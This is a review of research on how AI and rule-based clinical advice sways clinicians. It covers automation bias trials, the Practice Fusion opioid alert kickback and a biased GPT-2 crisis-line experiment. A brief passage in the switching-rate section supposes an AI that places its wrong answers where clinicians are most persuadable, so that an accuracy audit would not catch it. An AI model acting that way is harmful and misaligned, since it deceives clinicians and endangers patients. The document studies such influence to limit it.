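# Interface designs that limit undue influence of AI advice: evidence from clinical decision support

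## What it means to be unduly influenced by advice, and how it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice, alerts or predictions while they are making a decision. The oldest systems use rules that experts wrote. For example, an alert appears if a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient's record lists an allergy to it. Later systems make predictions using patterns found in data. One of them, the Epic Sepsis Model, scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The newest systems are large language models such as ChatGPT. A doctor can ask them about a case in ordinary language and get a diagnosis with reasons for it.

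Clinical decision support software is meant to influence clinicians' decisions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) either with AI support or in the standard way, with two readers. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the reading workload was 44% lower with AI. But the advice can also be wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. About 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians therefore have to follow good advice and reject bad advice. How well they do so depends partly on how the interface words the advice, when the advice appears, how much confidence it displays and who sees it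 first.

### Justified influence, honest error and manipulation

Undue influence moves a person towards an answer their own evidence does not support, by accident or by design. It is accidental in an honest error, where the model has the case wrong and the clinician goes along with it although the signs in the chart point elsewhere. It is deliberate in manipulation, where somebody who built, instructed or paid for the system wants the clinician to make a particular choice whatever the evidence is. For example, a drug company paid for an alert that steered doctors towards opioids. Influence is justified when the person's own evidence supports the new answer, as when a radiologist looks again at a patch of an image that the software has marked, sees a tumour there and changes the report.

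A clinician may have no way of knowing whether wrong advice is accidental or manipulative. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey*, warn that AI can introduce inaccurate or manipulative health content that people struggle to tell from reliable guidance. Accidental errors occur where the model is weak, but a manipulator can place wrong advice where the clinician is weak or where there is money to be made. Most experiments with clinicians have studied accidental errors, or errors that researchers planted to imitate them, so applying their results to manipulation requires further argument.

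### Deference, overreliance and underreliance

Deference means adopting the AI's answer because the AI gave it, whether or not the answer is right. It can be sensible, for example when a clinician has no view of their own and the tool has a good record on that kind of case.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself, including when the advice is wrong. The idea comes from aviation research that predates modern AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction, from omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors can cause a large drop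 in detection. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary screening.

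Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance, which is behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone short of time can follow a tool they distrust. They also expect more trouble from language models than from older tools, because the models give fluent, confident-sounding answers even when the content is made up, and cannot reliably express how uncertain they are.

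Underreliance gets less attention, though it may be just as harmful. Goh and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have prompted the model badly, but as Sánchez points out, the trial tested neither explanation. According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* concluded from similar data that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also outperforms the two working together.

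### Counting helpful and harmful switches

Take an experiment in which the clinician gives an answer, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. A helpful switch is a change from a wrong answer to right advice. A harmful switch is a change from a right answer to wrong advice. The raw number of each depends on how often the chance comes up, so the useful measures are fractions:

- helpful switching rate = helpful switches ÷ cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right
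- harmful switching rate = harmful switches ÷ cases where the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong

In an invented example of 100 cases, the clinician alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80 right. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases the clinician gets wrong than on the others. Multiplying their shares of right and wrong answers gives four groups of cases.

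| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right at first** | 56 cases: the advice confirms a right answer | 14 cases: wrong advice could spoil the answer |
| **Clinician wrong at first** | 24 cases: right advice could correct the answer | 6 cases: neither has the right answer |

Only the 24 and the 14 matter for what the advice does to accuracy. If *c* is the clinician's accuracy alone, *a* the AI's, *h* the helpful switching rate and *s* the harmful one, then

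final accuracy = *c* + *h*(1 − *c*)*a* − *s c*(1 − *a*).

If the clinician makes 60% of the possible helpful switches and 30% of the possible harmful ones, the switches correct 14.4 answers and introduce 4.2 errors, raising accuracy from 70% to 80.2%. The table shows the results for other rates.

| Clinician's behaviour | Helpful rate | Harmful rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advice | 0% | 0% | 70.0 |
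| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 80.2 |
| Half as much switching of both kinds | 30% | 15% | 75.1 |
| Fewer harmful switches only | 60% | 10% | 83.0 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 80.0 |
| Always knows which of the two is right | 100% | 0% | 94.0 |

The third row shows the problem with an interface that makes clinicians warier of all advice. It would halve the harmful switches but also lead to five fewer correct answers in every hundred. Researchers who looked only at wrong advice would consider it a success. Limiting undue influence takes more than reducing deference overall, because clinicians need to become better at telling right advice from wrong, so that the gap widens between how readily they take each.

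General wariness can still be worthwhile in some cases. Halving both rates gives up 7.2 corrections to prevent 2.1 spoiled answers, which is worthwhile if a spoiled answer does more than about 3.4 times the harm of a missed correction. This could happen if the wrong advice were an overdose and the right advice a slightly better antibiotic. Wariness could also be worthwhile if the advice were manipulative. If an AI with the same 80% accuracy saved its wrong answers for cases where it could persuade the clinician, and the harmful rate rose from 30% to 90%, final accuracy would fall to 71.8% and almost all of the benefit would be lost. An audit of the AI's accuracy would show nothing unusual.

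Assuming that the clinician and the AI make errors independently is a simplification, since a case that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If both were wrong in 12 cases instead of 6, right advice could correct only 18 answers and wrong advice could spoil only 8. The two rates also don't measure why clinicians switch. A clinician who switches to right advice without looking at the chart has made a helpful switch but has still deferred blindly, while one who sensibly follows a reliable tool will sometimes make a harmful switch. The harmful switching rate is therefore only a proxy for undue influence, though probably the best one available.

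### What studies usually record

Few studies report both rates. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of AI advice to clinicians, of which 18 measured what clinicians did with the advice. Eight of those counted how often the clinician agreed with the AI. This is a weak measure of influence because, in the example above, a clinician who never read the advice would still agree with it in at least 56 cases out of 100. Seven studies measured switching. In two of the seven, the answer was a quantity such as a drug dose, so the researchers used weight on advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A doctor who planned 10 mg, saw a recommendation of 20 mg and prescribed 15 mg has a weight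 on advice of 0.5. Only two studies looked specifically at agreement with wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept recommendations only when trust is warranted, instead of trying to raise trust in general.

*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) measured switching rates among 26 British general practitioners, who each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, 520 cases in all. For each patient, they prescribed, saw advice from a simulated decision support system, and could then change the prescription. The advice was right in 70% of cases, and the cases with wrong advice were chosen at random. The GPs' accuracy rose from 50.4% before the advice to 58.3% after it. They switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases, and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%.

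The GPs switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of all cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%, but they had far more chances to make the first kind of switch. They started out wrong in 49.6% of cases and got right advice in about 70% of those, so right advice could have corrected about 35 answers in every hundred cases. They corrected 13.1, a helpful switching rate of about 38%. They got wrong advice after a right answer in about 15 of every hundred cases and switched in 5.2, a harmful switching rate of about 34%. The GPs were therefore barely more willing to take right advice than wrong, and their accuracy improved because most of the advice was right.

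The thesis also supports this. Goddard found that the GPs were as likely to switch after bad advice as after good, and felt equally confident after a helpful switch and a harmful one. However, the set-up may have made it harder to tell good advice from bad than it is in a surgery. Goddard did not let the GPs reread the case once the advice had appeared, so that they could not improve simply by taking a second look, but this also stopped them from checking the advice against the case. Some switches may have come from uncertainty, since the GPs switched more when they were less sure initially. The sample was small, at 26 volunteers.

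In earlier studies that Goddard reviewed, 6% to 11% of all decisions were harmful switches, and a small meta-analysis found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Such figures are not a sound basis for ranking systems unless we know how often each system was wrong. If Goddard's simulator had erred in 5% of cases instead of 30%, the same GPs with the same harmful rate would have changed fewer than 1% of answers from right to wrong.

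More recent work with trainees suggests that beginners are the worst at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points across all participants, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6). *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students in the early, classroom years gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not seem able to tell when it was helping and when it was misleading them.

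### What happens when the advice is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of undue influence with medical images in 2023. Their 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. However,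 the readings did not affect any patient's care, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of the systems hospitals use.

Qazi and colleagues ran a comparable test with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

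Three physicians who did not know which group had written each answer scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The groups named the correct leading diagnosis in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the cases that contained it, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

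Qazi and colleagues concluded that wrong recommendations from a language model induce automation bias even in physicians with AI training. Every participant had taken a 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the course did not make these physicians immune. As Sánchez notes, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

The 14-point difference also combines two effects, because both groups had an AI. Physicians given flawed advice saw a wrong answer and missed out on a right one. The clinician in the 100-case example would reach 88% accuracy with advice that is always right and 49% with advice that is always wrong. Of that 39-point difference, 18 points are lost help and only 21 are harmful switches. The Dratsch figures mix the two effects as well. Neither comparison therefore gives a harmful switching rate, and the 14 points are not an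 estimate of how much worse the physicians did than they would have done with no AI.

### Is the bias about automation?

The trial's result could be the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. Doctors' diagnoses will also get worse after a false lead from a colleague, a textbook or a lab report. To show that automation matters, an experiment would have to present the same wrong advice as coming from a machine in one condition and from a person in another.

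In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant received six accurate diagnoses and two inaccurate ones. Radiologists and other physicians were both much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. In both cases with inaccurate advice, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI but followed it just as much, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected how much it influenced them.

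This is good evidence for the objection, but it is not conclusive. A study of 265 people could have missed a real difference, and a follow-up with the same X-rays did find one. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, and physicians were more accurate when the label said it came from an AI. One possible reason is that nobody in the follow-up saw the supposed AI make a mistake, and people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. If so, a machine label may increase deference until people see the first error. But the follow-up included no wrong advice, so it cannot show whether the extra deference would have done harm.

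The original idea of automation bias was that people stop looking because they assume the machine has looked, and wrong information does not explain this well. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing alerts, raises the concern that a tool meant as an extra layer of defence can replace the clinician's own search for errors, and notes that highly accurate automation makes the bias more common. This account better fits the breast-screening readers who missed more cancers when the AI marked nothing, though a reader who knows that the software marks cancers may take an unmarked image to mean there are none. A trial that scores only final diagnoses can't distinguish a doctor who checked and was misled from one who didn't check. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record what the doctors looked at.

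The harm to the patient is the same whichever explanation is right, but the remedy may differ. If clinicians place special trust in machines, reminding them that the advice comes from a machine, and that machines err, ought to help. If they accept wrong information from any source, such a reminder would do little, and the interface has to make the advice itself easier to check.

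## The opioid alert a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, an American company, gave doctors free software for keeping patient records. It earned part of its revenue by charging drug companies to create clinical alerts, which appeared on the doctor's screen during a visit. In 2016 it agreed to create an alert about pain for an opioid maker that paid it nearly $1 million, and the alert ran until spring 2019. Court documents call the opioid maker "Pharma Co. X". Sources told Reuters it was Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, according to Insurance Journal's *Opioid Kickback Probe Cites OxyContin Maker Purdue Pharma* (2020).

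The alert used simple rules, not AI. But unlike the errors in most experiments on clinical advice, its influence was deliberate and reached doctors treating real patients.

### How the companies designed the alert

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true. Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in autumn 2013. They discussed a tool to check whether patients were suitable for long-term opioids, including whether patients had a history of substance abuse, but instead built one to sell more of Purdue's extended-release opioids. These drugs enter the bloodstream slowly, act for longer than immediate-release opioids, and carry a greater risk of overdose and death.

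Practice Fusion's staff understood that Purdue was worried because doctors had become more aware of the dangers of opioids and were prescribing lower doses. They pitched the software as a way to "influence provider behavior". They targeted patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less profitable for Purdue. Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it to Purdue in person. The proposal also included a research study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

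Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted the alert with Purdue's director of electronic marketing. The Purdue director and a Practice Fusion account director then proposed edits to make the alert more likely to increase prescriptions. For example, the Purdue director suggested a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, expecting it to prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain, approved adding extended-release opioids to the treatment options.

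Purdue also asked for a menu listing the treatments named in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, with opioids added. The article, which was about preventing opioid abuse, warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain and called the benefits of opioids for such pain questionable. In March 2016, four months before the launch, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline that recommended non-opioid treatments over opioids for chronic pain and told doctors who started patients on opioids to begin with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guideline while developing the alert but left out its recommendations. Yet their contract said that the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products.

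### What appeared on the screen

There were three alerts:

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. The second suggested a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
3. The third told the doctor to make a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had scored four or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

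The doctor chose the plan from a drop-down menu of nine entries in alphabetical order. They included non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy, referral to a specialist, surgery and "Pain resolved". "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" was sixth. The menu did not name a Purdue product or recommend one entry over another.

Each entry in the menu is a real treatment or outcome, so a fact-checker would have found nothing false, but presenting them as equals was misleading. Official labelling reserved Purdue's main drug for pain severe enough to need round-the-clock, long-term opioid treatment when the alternatives were inadequate. But the menu offered extended-release opioids for patients who had moderate pain, had never tried an opioid, or had come in twice with unrelated short-term pains.

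Doctors had several reasons to think the alert was neutral information. The companies had deliberately left it "unbranded". It appeared in the same software that warned doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and a federal quality measure already called for them to record pain and plan a follow-up.

At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion told Purdue that the alert had already appeared during 21 million visits and that doctors were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. It also presented data showing that only 39% of patients on extended-release opioids had less pain afterwards, the lowest share for any treatment it compared, though these patients may have been harder to treat. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program because it had not had a proper legal review. The program continued, and the alert had appeared about 230 million times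 by the spring of 2019.

### The settlement

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. This was the first criminal case against a vendor of health-records software. The total was made up of a $25.4 million criminal fine, the forfeiture of $959,700 (the full price of the Purdue contract) and $118.6 million to settle civil claims. Some of the civil claims were that the company had obtained federal certification for its software dishonestly, so the $145 million was not only for the opioid alert.

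The company admitted that it had solicited and taken an illegal kickback from Purdue, that both sides expected the alert to increase prescriptions, and that Purdue's marketers had helped design it. It did not admit the wider civil allegations. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* alleges that Practice Fusion made fourteen such deals with drug companies between 2013 and 2017, including the one with Purdue. It also alleges that sponsors could choose the guidelines behind an alert and the criteria that triggered it, that they sometimes wrote the text, and that the alerts looked to doctors like unbiased medical information. For the pain alert, the admitted facts show that Purdue's staff asked for the menu and edited the workflow, but not who chose the pain-score thresholds.

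The company also admitted only that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This doesn't show that the alert caused the difference, because it appeared for patients in pain, and doctors with many such patients would prescribe more opioids anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) contains a stronger statement, that the alerts caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions". Practice Fusion would have to admit this only if prosecutors found that it had broken the agreement and not remedied the breach.

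Under the agreement, prosecutors deferred prosecution of two felony charges for three years. Practice Fusion had already removed all its sponsored alerts. It had to publish the emails, presentations and contracts behind the case, with Purdue's name blacked out, and pay for an independent organization that would approve any new sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020) barred current and former Practice Fusion employees from this role and required the organization to consult medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor, who would check that each alert was medically appropriate and "commercially neutral".

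In March 2022, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, announced in *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* that it had accused Practice Fusion of failing to replace its overseer after the first one resigned, denying the overseer adequate access to information and witnesses, and not paying some of the overseer's expenses. The company denied breaking the agreement but paid $200,000 and accepted an eleven-week extension.

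### What the alert did to prescribing

*The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025) looked for the alert's effect in Medicare records, which cover mainly older Americans. It followed about 57,000 physicians from 2013 to 2021. Of these, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion under a federal incentive program that began in 2011, years before the pain alert. The rest used other companies' software but worked in the same areas and specialties.

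The study used difference-in-differences, which compares how much prescribing changed in each group. This method accounts for any constant difference in prescribing between Practice Fusion's users and other doctors, and for changes over time shared by both groups. It assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the alert.

| Long-acting opioid claims per physician per year | Practice Fusion users | Other physicians | Gap |
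|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 | −1.3 |
| 2016–2018, alert running | 13.7 | 13.9 | −0.1 |
| 2019–2021, after the alert | 9.5 | 8.7 | +0.8 |

Long-acting opioids include the extended-release drugs that Purdue sold. Prescribing fell in both groups as regulators and the public turned against opioids, by 41% among Practice Fusion's users and 50% among other physicians. The alert therefore seems to have slowed the decline, leaving more prescriptions than there would otherwise have been.

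Li and Zhou then estimated the effect with a regression:

log(1 + claims) = *β* × (Practice Fusion user, 2016 or later) + physician effect + area-and-year effect + patient characteristics

The physician effect removes lasting differences between doctors, and the area-and-year effect removes anything that changed for all doctors in an area, such as a new state law. *β* is the extra change that remains among Practice Fusion's users. They made 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims than expected in 2016–2018, or about 0.8 more per physician per year, and 11.6% more in 2019–2021.

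The gap grew year by year while the alert was running and then levelled off, so the second figure does not mean that doctors responded more strongly once the alert had gone. The 5.9% is an average that includes 2016, when the alert was live for only half the year, while the second figure measures the gap after it had reached its full size. Li and Zhou also count all of 2019 as "after", although the alert ran until that spring.

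### Could something else explain it?

Doctors were not randomly assigned to Practice Fusion. Its free software may have attracted small practices, for instance, which may have been slower to give up opioids. Li and Zhou have some good evidence against this. Before 2016, Practice Fusion's users prescribed slightly fewer long-acting opioids than other doctors, and the gap showed no clear trend. After 2016, they did not prescribe significantly more short-acting opioids, antibiotics or antipsychotics, which they might have done if they were generally slow to change. Doctors also very rarely switched software, so keen opioid prescribers are unlikely to have moved to Practice Fusion for the alert.

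However, the data cover only three years before the alert, which is not much for establishing a trend. Li and Zhou tested how far the groups could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result stopped being significant. It remained significant at the usual 5% level if the yearly drift after 2016 was up to three-quarters of the largest yearly drift before it, but only at the weaker 10% level if the drift was as large as that earlier maximum. The result is fairly solid, but a moderate difference in trends could account for it.

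Patient demand is a more serious rival explanation for the years after the alert. Opioids are addictive, so a patient who started on them in 2017 might still have asked for them in 2020. The prescriptions would then have continued even if the doctor's judgment had returned to normal.

Li and Zhou found that Practice Fusion's users prescribed long-acting opioids to 4.3% more patients in 2019–2021, while the average supply per patient did not change significantly. They take this as a sign that doctors were prescribing to new patients. But patients who started during the alert and never stopped would produce the same pattern. The test of supply per patient also covers only about 6% of the yearly records in the main analysis.

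Doctors who moved provide a better test, because they would mostly have left their old patients behind. Among physicians who moved to a new city after 2019, Practice Fusion's users made about 14% more long-acting claims than expected, and among those who changed their main workplace, about 15% more. Both figures are close to the main result, though the 14% figure is significant only at the 10% level. The analysis covers all of 2019 to 2021, so some of the prescriptions may date from before the move.

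Private insurance records show a similar pattern. In areas with 1% more Practice Fusion users, spending on Purdue's products was 0.15% higher while the alert ran and 0.53% higher afterwards. The same pattern held for patients using these products for the first time, who could not have been requesting them because of an existing addiction to them. But the records do not identify the doctor, so they cannot show whether Practice Fusion users were responsible for the higher spending.

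Taken together, the tests make it unlikely that addicted patients account for the whole effect. Some of the influence probably did outlast the alert.

### How much was a lasting change in judgment?

Li and Zhou estimate that lasting changes in doctors' judgment explain about 54% of the alert's effect in 2016–2018. In their model, the effect in 2016 comes entirely from the alert itself, because doctors had not seen it before. In 2017 and 2018, the effect also comes from habits doctors had formed in earlier years. The estimated average effect is 2.4 extra long-acting opioid claims per 10,000 claims of all kinds, and it falls to 1.1 when the habit terms are set to zero.

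The 54% figure depends on treating 2016 as a full year of exposure. The alert began on July 6, so doctors saw it for less than half of that year, and the later alerts appeared for many patients only after repeated pain scores. A full year of alerts could have had twice the effect of half a year even if no doctor formed a habit. In Li and Zhou's estimates, the effect roughly doubled from 2016 to 2017, so the 54% could be much too high. The effect's persistence after 2019 is better evidence that doctors' judgment changed, but it doesn't measure what share of the earlier effect was habit.

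Doctors with little experience of these drugs seem to have been the most affected. Those who had made no long-acting opioid claims in 2015 made about 18% more than expected while the alert ran, and the estimated effect fell to zero for those who had made about three. This fits Practice Fusion's plan to reach patients who were new to opioids. But some of the difference may be a statistical artefact. Heavier prescribers had more room to cut back whatever software they used, and the regression has no separate term for that. The effect was also smaller among doctors with older patients, perhaps because those doctors worried more about side effects.

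### What reduced the effect, and what did not

State rules did not narrow the gap between the groups. Li and Zhou looked at states that limited the length of opioid prescriptions and at states with prescription monitoring programs, databases where doctors check what a patient has already received. The estimates there were similar to the national ones or slightly larger. Most of the limits applied only to short-term pain, and doctors often had to leave their records software to check the database, whereas the alert appeared within the software. The rules may still have reduced opioid prescribing overall, because an equal fall in both groups would leave the gap unchanged.

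Public awareness of the manipulation may have reduced its lasting effect. The public first learned what Practice Fusion had done from the settlement in January 2020. Li and Zhou divided states by how often people searched Google for "Practice Fusion" in 2020 and 2021. The lasting increase in claims was about 9% in states with more searches and 22% in states with fewer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because states with more searches may have differed in other ways, such as how closely local newspapers followed the opioid crisis. Many of the searches probably came from staff trying to log in to the software. National search interest also didn't spike when the settlement was announced, as it should have if people had been reading about the scandal. The comparison does not establish that doctors correct their habits when they learn that somebody has manipulated them, though the idea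 is reasonable.

### Which features carried the influence

Li and Zhou measured the effect of the alert as a whole, so their results cannot show which features caused it. The design documents and the comparison with state rules give some clues.

The alert's timing probably mattered, because it appeared while the doctor was deciding how to treat a particular patient and returned at visit after visit. The order of the steps may have mattered too. A doctor who has just recorded a pain score and gone through a page of questions about pain has a reason to act, and the next screen listed options. The menu didn't rank them, so it left out the most useful part of the medical guidance, which was to try other treatments first, and advice can therefore push people towards an option without recommending it.

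The alert's unbranded menu did not reveal the sponsor, so doctors could not recognize it as advertising and discount it, as they can with a banner. In 2014, a Practice Fusion employee received an internal warning that selling influence over clinical decisions had legal implications, unlike a marketing program that displayed a banner.

A careful doctor could have noticed that the menu presented extended-release opioids and physical therapy as equal options, which conflicted with the drug's label and the CDC guideline. The doctor could not have seen the payment or the marketers' edits. Most doctors would not have noticed a change in their own behavior either, because the average effect was less than one extra claim a year while their opioid prescribing was falling. Detecting the pattern required records from thousands of doctors, which Practice Fusion had and used to show Purdue that the alert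 was working.

A line on the screen naming the sponsor would have been easy to add and would have given doctors a reason to check the menu. Nobody tested such a line here, so we don't know how many prescriptions it would have prevented. Independent review before launch requires less work from busy doctors, and a medical expert who compared this menu with the guideline would have found the problem quickly. But reviewers can act only if the vendor discloses that an alert has a sponsor, and a company hiding a kickback has a strong incentive not to. This menu would also have been easier to review than a conversational AI, which can word its advice differently for each user, because every doctor saw the same nine entries.

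## Telling clinicians what to do versus describing the risk

Prescriptive advice names an action, such as starting antibiotics. Descriptive advice reports only a finding or a risk, such as a high chance of sepsis, and leaves the clinician to decide what to do. Descriptive advice seems safer because the clinician has to think before acting on it. One large experiment supports this, since clinicians followed a biased AI's recommendations but not its warning flags. In a later experiment, however, specialists made better decisions when an AI recommended a single treatment than when it listed treatments to avoid. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two experiments compared different things.

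### Recommendations and flags from a biased AI

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each read eight call summaries, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Both kinds of mistake are dangerous, because a violent patient may hurt the medics and police may endanger a nonviolent patient.

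The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so one participant might read about a white man and another about an African-American man in the same situation. Some summaries identified the man as Muslim, and the others did not mention religion.

To build the biased AI, the researchers further trained GPT-2, an early language model, on just 2,000 short example sentences. This made it much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. An unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often whatever the man's race or religion. Nadis (2022) reports in *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* that participants did not know which version they had, or that the AI could be biased.

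Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag with the text "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the AI's output was medical help, the recommendation group saw advice to send it and the flag group saw no flag. The instructions already linked violence to calling the police, so the flag and the recommendation gave participants almost the same information.

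There were five groups of 79 to 102 clinicians, one without AI and one for each combination of wording and bias. The table gives the clinicians' odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals. A value above 1 means they called the police more often.

| Group | African-American v. white man | Muslim v. religion not mentioned | AI suggested police v. did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | – |
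| Recommendation, unbiased | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) |
| Recommendation, biased | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) |
| Flag, unbiased | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) |
| Flag, biased | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |

Clinicians showed no significant bias on their own or when a biased AI only flagged the risk, but they did when it recommended what to do. Under biased recommendations, the odds ratio for calling the police was 1.54 for African-American men compared with white men. At that ratio, a clinician who would call the police for 40% of white men would call them for about 51% of African-American men in the same situations. Non-experts followed the same pattern, with odds ratios of 1.55 for African-American men and 1.72 for Muslim men under biased recommendations, so clinical training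 gave no visible protection.

Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not prove that the groups differ. A rough comparison using the published intervals suggests that wording changed how clinicians treated Muslim men (p ≈ 0.03), but the difference for African-American men could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25). There is much stronger evidence that clinicians followed the biased AI less when it used flags (p < 0.001).

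### Did the flags improve judgment or only weaken the advice?

Flags also weakened the unbiased AI's influence. Among clinicians, the odds ratio for following it fell from 2.74 with recommendations to 1.57 with flags. Among non-experts, it fell from 2.87 to 1.18, which is not significantly different from what ignoring the AI would produce. This looks like the interface in the 100-case example that makes people warier of both good and bad advice.

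Clinicians may have been more discerning than that, because they followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased AI flagged more calls overall, and that clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call the police so often. If so, they noticed the number of flags rather than the bias. They might have followed a biased AI that flagged more African-American men but kept the total the same by flagging fewer white men.

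The experiment cannot show whether flags led to better decisions, because the researchers measured unequal treatment and did not define a right answer for each call. Without right answers, nobody can calculate the rates of helpful and harmful switching. The comparison of wordings is also slightly uneven. The recommendations pushed participants in one direction or the other on every call, while the flags pushed them only towards the police. Some of the difference may come from this and not from the words "you should".

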